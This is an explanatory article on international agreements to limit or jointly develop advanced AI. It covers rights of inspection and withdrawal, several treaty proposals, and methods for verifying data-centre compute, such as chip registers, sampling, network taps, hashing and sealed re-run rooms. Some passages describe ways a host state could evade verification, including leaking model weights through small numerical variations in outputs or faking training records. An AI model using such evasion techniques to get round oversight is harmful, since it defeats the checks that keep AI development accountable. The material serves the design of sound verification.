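# International rights to inspect advanced AI development and to leave an AI agreement

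## What are rights of inspection and departure, and who has proposed them for AI?

A right of inspection in an international agreement is a legal entitlement to enter places in another state, examine equipment and records there, and question the people who work with them, to check whether that state is keeping the agreement's rules. A right of departure is an entitlement to end one's obligations under an agreement, usually after a period of notice and sometimes after meeting further conditions. Arms control treaties have contained both for decades. Since 2023, a handful of researchers and advocacy groups have drafted international arrangements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these arrangements would open data centres, AI models or research to some outside scrutiny, but fewer set out how a member would leave.

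The drafts cover the two rights separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts surprise inspections in Article X of its model treaty and withdrawal in Article XV. But the value of each right depends on the other. A government will sign more readily if it knows it can leave, but inspecting its rivals will reassure it less if it knows they can leave too.

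### Access by consent

No state has a general right to inspect another. States are sovereign equals under the United Nations Charter, so foreign officials need the host's permission to inspect a laboratory or data centre. Governments usually give that permission in advance, through a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, any party (a state bound by the treaty) can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site controlled by another party. Each party agreed to such inspections when it joined. States can also settle the terms individually at a later stage. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, as Scher and colleagues point out, each country settled the details of its inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks civilian nuclear material.

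The exception is a binding decision of the UN Security Council, which can impose measures on a state that threatens international peace. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Even a binding decision did not reliably give inspectors access, and Iraq's resistance eventually led to an American and British bombing campaign in 1998. Most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is developed in the United States and China. Each can veto a Security Council resolution, so any inspection of either country will depend on its consent.

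A sovereign state can always stop complying with a treaty if it is ready to bear the consequences. A right of departure, set out in the treaty's withdrawal clause, makes leaving lawful and gives it a procedure. Arms control treaties often use a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The party must announce its withdrawal and then wait out a notice period before it is free of the treaty.

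Who holds each right varies. Inspectors may come from another party, as they did under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. They may also come from a new body created by the members, or from an existing agency such as the IAEA, which already has trained staff and rules on secrecy. Treaty withdrawal clauses apply to states. Companies are not parties to treaties, but a company might move abroad, end its contract with an international project or sell its shares in one. Researchers can leave by resigning or emigrating, and they take what they know with them. For this reason, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics. They also suggest that parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

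### What there is to inspect

A developer makes an AI model in a training run, a computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Copies are small. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a wallet-sized drive. Making the weights is expensive because it takes the computing power, or compute, of thousands of specialised chips. Compute can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and developers describe the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

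The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs above 10^22, and leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. The H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its yardstick, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them together can perform about 1.6 × 10^16, enough to reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. Scher and colleagues chose their limits so that the largest unmonitored group would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the proposed limit.

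Verification covers all the ways a party satisfies itself that others are keeping the rules. Most proposals begin with data centres because AI chips are scarce and power-hungry. States can find many data centres from outside through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think on-site inspection, in which inspectors physically visit, is necessary to determine what the chips inside are computing. A host with secrets to protect will insist on managed access, which lets inspectors check what they need while the host shields unrelated material. The common fear is that inspectors will miss a covert project, meaning AI development that a state hides from them.

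These plans are for controlling, or jointly building, AI well beyond present systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all of it. Inspectors cannot test for superintelligence that nobody has built yet, so Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to create it. Inspectors would therefore need to show that a training run was too large, but not what its owners intended.

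### Why speed matters

The closest outside look at the pace of frontier development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

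The factor of two is a central estimate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may make AI look more capable than it is. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is better read as a possibility that treaty designers have to allow for than as a forecast.

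Inspection findings go out of date sooner when AI development speeds up. Scher and colleagues propose that each party update its register of chips every 90 days. If development doubled in speed, as much progress would occur between updates as previously occurred in 180 days. Similarly, a twelve-month notice period for leaving an agreement gives the remaining parties a year to respond, but at double speed that year would contain two years of progress at the old pace.

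Faster progress also shortens breakout time, the time a state would need, after leaving or cheating, to build what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years they would fall by a factor of nine, so a model that once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fit just under their ban. If such gains came twice as fast, one year would be enough. METR measured performance on tasks, not this kind of efficiency, so the doubled rate is only an illustration. But as long as efficiency keeps improving, a compute limit will allow more capable models each year unless someone lowers it.

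METR's assessment is also an example of inspection without a right to inspect, because Anthropic let the evaluators in voluntarily and kept the power to redact non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR had reserved the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and did so. A rival government would hardly accept a report on those terms, and would want secrecy rules that the inspected company could not set.

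### Two kinds of regime

The proposals fall into two broad kinds, and the rights of inspection and departure mean different things in each. In an agreement to limit AI, states cap or halt some AI development on their own territory. In a shared AI project, several states jointly own and oversee one development effort.

Under an agreement to limit AI, inspectors look for violations such as an undeclared group of chips or an oversized training run. They can confirm that a declared data centre complies, but can never be quite sure that no undeclared one exists. A state that leaves the agreement is again free to train AI without those limits. It can also send the inspectors home, because their right to be there came from the same treaty. The other parties then lose both the state's commitment to the limits and their ability to inspect it, just when they most want to know what it is doing.

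In a shared project, the partners' inspectors examine a known site, the common laboratory, to check what it is training, whose instructions the model will follow and whether anyone has copied the weights. Leaving is more like breaking up a business partnership, because there is property to divide. A member that hosts the data centres might keep most of the project, while one that contributed only money might keep little beyond what its scientists remember. The founders will not want a rival programme, so a shared project usually also needs some limits on outsiders and members. Checking those limits involves the harder task of searching for hidden chips.

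### Proposals to limit AI development

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They want the United States and China to lead the effort and as many other states as possible to join. Those two countries would be the initial members of an Executive Council, which would govern a technical body with a Director-General. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could act alone to tighten limits for thirty days.

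A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion, so China or the United States could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on other means to cover these two leading powers. No training run above 10^22 FLOP could begin anywhere in the coalition unless American and Chinese inspectors were both present and both approved it in writing. Each of the two countries would also run its own verification effort, with full access to whatever the technical body learns. Inspection would also involve interviewing researchers and stationing auditors inside organisations whose work comes close to what the draft forbids.

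A parallel draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives more of this work to a new agency, the ISIA. Under *Article IV*, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council is enough to grant exemptions. The two drafts share much of their substance, but the book's draft relies on international staff to inspect on behalf of all members, while the other is based on the assumption that the US and Chinese governments will believe only what their own people have seen. That seems the safer assumption about those two governments, though it leaves every other member dependent on them.

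*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends a slowdown instead of a long halt. It describes a scenario, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026), published on 9 July, reported the call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* why the plan does not simply stop AI development. Arms control deals tend to collapse after a while, some hidden chips will escape any search, and better methods will eventually make it possible to build dangerous AI on modest hardware, so the parties should use the time while the deal holds. In the scenario, they raise a shared ceiling on capability step by step, pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most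 capable humans, and use those systems to work on making AI safe.

Plan A also starts with the United States and China. Other countries join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers, in return for data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth. The two powers may send auditors into each other's licensed data centres and into the chip factories. The project estimates that this would cover about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* says that frontier companies would also have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, while keeping the weights closed. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee writes that this would be very hard to achieve, since companies would lose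 their most valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead. The employee expects that governments would have to settle for something narrower based on third-party auditors.

Plan A lacks a rule for settling disagreements between governments. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements exist to replace such contests with a procedure, and that neither government would make its economy vulnerable to the other without knowing how they would settle disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better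 design, and still thought openness and case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation.

The critic has the stronger argument, at least on inspection. Auditors can establish that a company is training a model in a certain way, but not that the practice is too dangerous to allow. If the parties haven't agreed on how to settle that question, each alarming discovery becomes a crisis between heads of government. The MIRI draft does include a procedure, but two members each have a veto, so they can deadlock. The old limits then stay in place but become less restrictive in practice as methods improve.

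### A project that several states would own

The most concrete recent plan for a shared project is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a January research note that he describes as work in progress. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation through which the United States and its partners built a satellite communications network from the 1960s on. The project would aim to develop AGI, and then superintelligence, under the control of several mostly democratic governments. It would also aim for at least a short monopoly, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

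The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in later. Countries that stay out but refrain from frontier training would count as "in good standing" and receive some equity and access to models. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

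Each country's votes are proportional to its equity. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders share 15 per cent, countries in good standing get 10 per cent, and later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. MacAskill wants a stronger check on major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, but his note contains two versions of it. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, which the United States might be able to reach alone. Companies may buy equity but get no vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent.

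Under this plan, members may train a model outside the project above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight, to confirm that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The MIRI draft bans training above a thousandth of that threshold, so the two plans differ widely on what counts as dangerous. MacAskill does not say who would carry out the oversight or what they could demand to see. The partners also need protection against their largest member. Half of the computing would be on American soil, and the founders' leaders would all have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold a part of the encrypted weights. These measures guard against a partner seizing the project, but the draft treaty has no article on peaceful withdrawal.

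### Certification and shareholding

An earlier proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would keep international inspectors out of most companies. National regulators would oversee firms, and an International AI Organization would certify states whose regulation met an agreed minimum. The model comes from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for national aviation authorities and leaves the airlines to them. States with leading AI companies would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors were there to copy technology. Smaller states could ask the International AI Organization to monitor firms for them.

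The proposal aimed for consistent safety standards across borders, with membership open to all states. The board would include states with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society. Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A state could leave simply by giving up its certificate, but it would lose its markets. The scheme covered only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues excluded systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, expecting progress there to be slower. A government could therefore remove its most advanced project from the regime without leaving, by moving it into a defence ministry. That was perhaps a reasonable compromise for getting started in 2023,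 but it seems harder to justify if the main worry is a race between two governments.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model without most of these arrangements. Private companies would continue developing AGI under the law of their home country, and people and governments everywhere would buy shares in them. This is meant to spread profit and influence widely, and to give powerful actors abroad a reason to protect the company rather than race it. In Bostrom's example, a single country might hold up to 20 per cent. Shares would carry one, ten or a thousand votes each, and those with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government, probably that of the United States, could still block a dangerous product, but would commit not to nationalise the company or force foreigners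 to sell their shares.

In Bostrom's model, a foreign government has roughly the access of a large investor with a vote. Bostrom says it could also use diplomacy, sue in American courts and, as a last resort, seize data centres on its own soil. International agreements could add to these powers, but the model does not depend on them. A government leaves by selling its shares. This changes little for anyone else's security, because shareholding never assured anyone that a rival state had stopped building AI. Bostrom argues that the model could work soon, with existing laws and property norms, and in that respect it has a real advantage over treaties that no government has offered to sign.

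### What exit does to assurance

Treaty-based plans still face a tension between the two rights. A government weighing an agreement on AI cannot know what the technology will look like in five years, whether its rivals will cheat, or whether the limits will turn out to be mistaken, so a right to leave makes joining less frightening. But its partners face the same decision, and they want inspections to give them confidence about the future, which inspectors can provide only partly. A clean report shows that a state is complying now. If that state may lawfully leave on twelve months' notice, the report protects its partners for those twelve months plus the breakout time that follows. A shorter notice period makes joining easier but reduces the protection that each clean report gives.

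Scher and colleagues write that if one country withdraws and races for superintelligence, others might follow, so the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal. They still keep the supreme-interests clause, in the familiar language of national sovereignty, but a departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision before the notice period ends. It also remains open to sabotage or attack if it later tries to build what the treaty forbade. A state that left on those terms would regain very little of the freedom it gave up by joining, and a cautious government reading Article XV before signing might well conclude that it could not meaningfully leave.

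## What would inspectors check at a data centre, and how?

Inspectors at a data centre would have to check that the chips the host declared are there and that they are doing the work the host says they are. Governments could start checking that the chips are there almost at once, by using paperwork, visiting sites and counting chips. Checking what work the chips are doing requires recording equipment and secure computers that engineers have designed but not yet tested as a whole.

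*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which need little preparation, rely on people through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

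### How low the limits are

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for inspectors to enforce. Besides its approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and its ban above 10^24, it caps post-training, the further training of an existing model, at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many of them are public. Those copies can't be recalled, but the cap would limit how far people may lawfully improve them.

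Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computing instead. They call their figures best guesses. They count operations both as a raw total and as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, then use the higher number so that a developer cannot lower the count by changing format.

These limits are very low for a large data centre. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^20 operations a second, so they would pass the approval threshold in under two minutes and the level at which training is banned in under three hours. Real training might run at half that speed, but inspectors would still be looking for a forbidden job that could take less than a day.

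### The register and the sales records

Inspectors would start with a register of chips. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents into declared facilities and to submit the register, which lists the chips' type, number, location, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners keep their chips, and a large data centre can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to house it in a bigger facility and use it remotely.

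From then on, a party must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the move. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within twelve hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

A register is useful because it commits the host to specific claims that inspectors can disprove, though the register alone doesn't show that those claims are true. It requires no new technology, but it reveals to rivals where a country's computing is and how much there is, which they may want to know for military reasons. Washington and Moscow accepted a similar disclosure under the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons.

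Inspectors can then compare the register with what the industry sold. Chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server companies such as Dell and Lenovo, have records of their customers. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors spot-check those records from the past few years. The researchers expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

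For new chips, the checks can begin at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one type of machine needed to produce them. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction and confirming who has them along the way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a violator may not need one conspicuous building.

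Sales records are least helpful for chips that have already left legal trade. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Comparing chips against these records might show that some are missing, but not where they are now. Opening the records would expose companies' customers and order sizes, but not their AI models. Inspectors could begin with existing paperwork, but tracing chips that have changed hands several times would take longer.

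### Counting the chips

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if hosts let them in. Counting every chip at a large site would be slow, but a random sample is enough to detect a large shortfall. Inspectors pick entries from the register, and the host has to show them each chip.

Suppose that a fraction f of the declared chips is missing. Each check then has a probability of 1 − f of finding the chip in its place, and n checks in a row all do so with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

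P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

and the number of checks the inspectors need is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

At a site with 100,000 declared chips, inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of noticing a shortfall need about 300 checks if 1 per cent of the chips (1,000) are missing, and about 3,000 checks if 0.1 per cent (100) are missing. For a given percentage missing, the size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed. At a site with a million chips, 300 checks would give about the same chance of noticing a 1 per cent shortfall, although that shortfall would be 10,000 chips.

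Small diversions are much harder to find. The MIRI draft treats 17 H100s as a cluster that needs monitoring. Inspectors would have to check about one chip in six to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 17 were missing from a site of 100,000. Sampling is therefore a rather poor way to enforce a threshold of sixteen chips, though it is good for confirming that nobody has emptied a hall.

A chip may also be missing because it is away for repair or because the register contains a mistake, so its absence doesn't prove cheating. The host would have to account for it, and the rule on broken chips makes it easier to insist on an explanation. The method works best if each chip has an identifier that is hard to forge. The method reveals the site's layout and equipment, but nothing about the software.

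Counting chips at declared sites does not help inspectors find undeclared sites. They draw their sample from the host's own register, which omits any chip the host did not declare. Inspectors could examine all 100,000 chips on the register, find every one in place, and still learn nothing about a second building elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that its plan would cover 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and counting at declared sites would not find the remaining 1.5 per cent.

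### Keeping watch between visits

A count is accurate only for the day of the visit. To keep it accurate, inspectors can seal equipment and leave cameras running. Data centres already use security cameras, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A seal shows afterwards that someone opened a server, but does not stop them from doing so.

The MIRI draft would also allow inspectors to stay on site continuously. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in the United States, where the nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

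These methods already work, up to a point. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices alone could withstand a highly capable state, and assumes that people or sensors will also watch the building. Even perfect seals and cameras would show only that nobody has moved or tampered with the chips. They would not show whether the chips are training a forbidden model, because a rack doing that looks much like one answering customers' questions.

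Power meters give more direct evidence of the chips' activity. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could use power draw and other measurements to estimate a site's total computing, then subtract the work the host declared. Anything left over would need an explanation. The readings reveal little about the host's models, but the estimates are rough. Baker and colleagues think such methods are most suitable where a small share of undeclared computing would not matter much.

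Under the MIRI limits, a measurement error of one per cent would matter a great deal. At a 100,000-chip site, that is 1,000 chips, which could complete a banned run in about twelve days at full speed. MacAskill proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training outside his shared project, which the same 1,000 chips would take about 32 years to reach. If negotiators chose the higher limit, inspectors could tolerate far rougher measurements, but the agreement would also permit far more capable models.

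Inspectors could restrict what the chips do instead of measuring it. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Inference, or running a finished model, needs to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code, so it would reveal few secrets. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a speed limit that prevents large training runs today may not prevent them in a few years.

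### Approving a training run

The MIRI draft requires the host to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the technical body before starting it, and to supply all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, either at the site or through a secure system that logs their access and protects against copying. They can refuse the run if the host does not give them enough access.

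The American and Chinese inspectors then check at the site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The run needs written approval from both sides, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. During the run, the developer can make small changes that the technical body approved beforehand. The body can ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and order a pause if its staff find worrying abilities or behaviour.

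This procedure could start without new technology, since it relies mainly on people reading code. It shows that the proposed run is allowed, but not that the chips then run that code and nothing else, so inspectors would still need some way to monitor the work. It also exposes more confidential information than any other step. An American company would have to show Chinese officials how it trains its models, and a Chinese company would have to do the same for American officials. Experts could still remember useful ideas despite a ban on removing storage devices.

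The number of requests could also be a problem. If a large site can exceed the threshold in under two minutes, a busy laboratory might need permission for many routine experiments each day. The draft's restrictions on AI research would reduce the number of requests, and the technical body could presume approval for safe categories such as medical technology, but the remaining runs would still have to wait for two rival governments to approve them.

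### Recording what goes in and out

To learn what the chips did, inspectors need a record that the host cannot alter later and that the inspectors cannot read. Cryptographic hashes make this possible. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data. The same data always produce the same hash, any change to the data produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. The host can therefore commit itself to the data by giving inspectors the hash, without revealing the data.

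*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes applying this to all data entering or leaving a data centre. The design uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use them to monitor trading. The design builds on the taps that Baker and colleagues describe and on an Oxford proposal by Harack and colleagues for "digital perimeters" around clusters.

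All the cables between the chips and the outside world would pass through a gateway. The gateway would first overwrite the spare fields in each packet of data and even out the timing, so that neither could easily carry a hidden message. It would then compute hashes of the contents and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the host stored the data. Later, the inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the host would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

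The arithmetic is the same as for counting chips. If the host has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. This is an advantage at a site that handles millions of packets a second.

Taps at the edge of the site do not directly detect computing that stays inside it. Cankaya and colleagues want to stop a host from getting the results of undeclared work out of the site. This works only if the results can't leave except through the tapped cables, so guards and sensors have to cover the rest of the building. Baker and colleagues also consider taps between the chips inside a cluster, which would reveal much more of the work, but the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts.

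The largest remaining weakness is that information can be hidden in the models' own answers. Computers often get very slightly different results when they repeat an AI calculation, so any later check has to allow small differences, which could be used to hide information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 as evidence that this is possible at scale.

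Similar components already exist, but the complete gateway still needs testing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. A government interested in verification could afford to fund one.

### Re-running a sample

A matching hash proves only that the host has handed over the original data. To find out whether the declared work generated those data, someone has to repeat the work. Cankaya gives the example of a single request to an AI model. The request enters the data centre and the answer leaves, mixed with other traffic. The tap hashes the whole stream without interpreting it, and the host logs which hashes belong to which job.

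Later, the inspectors happen to pick those hashes. The host sends the original data, and the details needed to repeat the job, into a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers there reassemble the request, run the model and check whether it gives the same answer. They also check whether the rules allow the work, for instance whether the model is on an approved list. If nothing is wrong, the inspectors learn little more than that the sample passed. The confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

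If the host cannot produce matching data, it has failed the check. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the host may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If inspectors accept every claim of a malfunction, cheating becomes less risky, but if they treat every error as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before they rely on it, and to agree in advance how an investigation will proceed. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary shutdowns.

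A small sample can still deter a state that wants its cheating to stay secret. According to Cankaya, the probability of detection multiplied by the state's loss if discovered must exceed its expected gain. Better sampling raises the probability of detection, but the loss depends on how the other parties respond, which engineers cannot determine.

These designs are further along for inference than for training, which most of the proposed treaties would limit. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and the chips exchange far more data than a chatbot sends to its users. Baker and colleagues describe re-running random segments of a training run to see whether the results roughly match the host's records. However, a host might be able to produce convincing records of training it never did, and the tests for detecting this need more research. Scher and Thiergart add that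 re-running requires computing infrastructure that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

### Why both sides must trust the equipment

A reading from a measuring device is useful for a treaty only if both sides believe it, but whoever controls the device can misuse it. If the host supplies the device, the inspectors will suspect that it conceals violations. If the inspectors supply it, the host will suspect that it steals secrets or could sabotage the data centre.

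Inspectors could in principle use the AI chips themselves to check what was run. Some chips already contain security features meant to certify which program they ran, and Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most precise results. But researchers have repeatedly broken similar features, sometimes on small budgets, and one side would usually have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies. Hardware flaws are also hard to repair after manufacture. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

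Cankaya recommends that researchers put very little effort into building a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. After three decades of trying, nuclear arms control specialists have produced mutually trusted electronics for only the simplest tasks.

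The newer designs have each side check the other's equipment instead. The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter, for example, can be just two glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into both. When the inspectors' device sends out a hash, a splitter gives the host an identical copy. The host recomputes the hash from its own data to confirm that the device sent nothing else. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

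The sealed room works in a similar way. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They all do the same work, and no result leaves the room unless their results match. Both sides still have to trust the glass, the guards and the walls, and hope that the three sets of computers do not share a flaw. That is still much less to ask than for China to trust an American processor.

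### What the host gives away

The sealed room would protect secrets better than a code review by foreign officials, but it would also put many secrets in one place. Computers that the inspectors control would handle model weights, customers' data and training data there, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. However, Cankaya thinks the room might need only three server racks, which are far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

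How much a host reveals also depends on who does the checking. Baker and colleagues compare fixed software, human auditors and AI auditors. Fixed software can be limited to reporting a pass or fail, but its designers have to anticipate every case. A human expert can investigate anything unexpected, but will remember what they find. An AI auditor could also investigate, and its operators could then wipe its memory, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough to do this.

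Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development, but that greater physical access could often make up for missing technology. The newer designs may be ready sooner because they use mostly existing components, but nobody has yet shown that they work against a hostile state. A government that wanted strict inspections next year would have to reveal much more to its rivals than a government that could wait for better equipment.

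Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to inspect. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. That may be the only way to get such sites into an agreement, but inspectors would then rely more heavily on the least proven methods at the most secretive sites. The draft's fallback needs no new technology. If the technical body decides it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the host must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

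## Can inspectors keep up with research and with fast-improving models?

Chip counts and network taps measure how much computing a state uses, but not how much capability its developers get from it. The capability they get from the same computing keeps rising as researchers find better algorithms and training data, so a treaty that limited only computing would permit more capable models every year. To prevent that, inspectors would have to follow research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to count.

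### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Cotra describes a model's overall capability as "effective compute", the product of the computing spent on training and a multiplier for the quality of the methods:

E = A × C

C is the number of FLOP in the training run, and A rises whenever researchers find a more efficient method. A treaty can cap C at 10^24 FLOP, but E will still grow as fast as A does. If A grows by a factor r each year, the parties would have to cut the limit to 10^24 / r^t FLOP after t years to keep the permitted models from becoming more capable.

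The historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite corresponds to r = 3. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests a higher r. Cotra reasons that if better methods explain the doubling while training compute grows no faster than before, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast to make up the difference, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because growth compounds, this would raise the yearly factor from 3 to between 3^2.5 (about 16) and 3^3 (27).

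| Yearly gain from better methods | Limit after one year that would match 10^24 FLOP today | Time until a run of 10^22 FLOP matches 10^24 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (historical trend) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 50 months |
| 16-fold | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 20 months |
| 27-fold | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 17 months |

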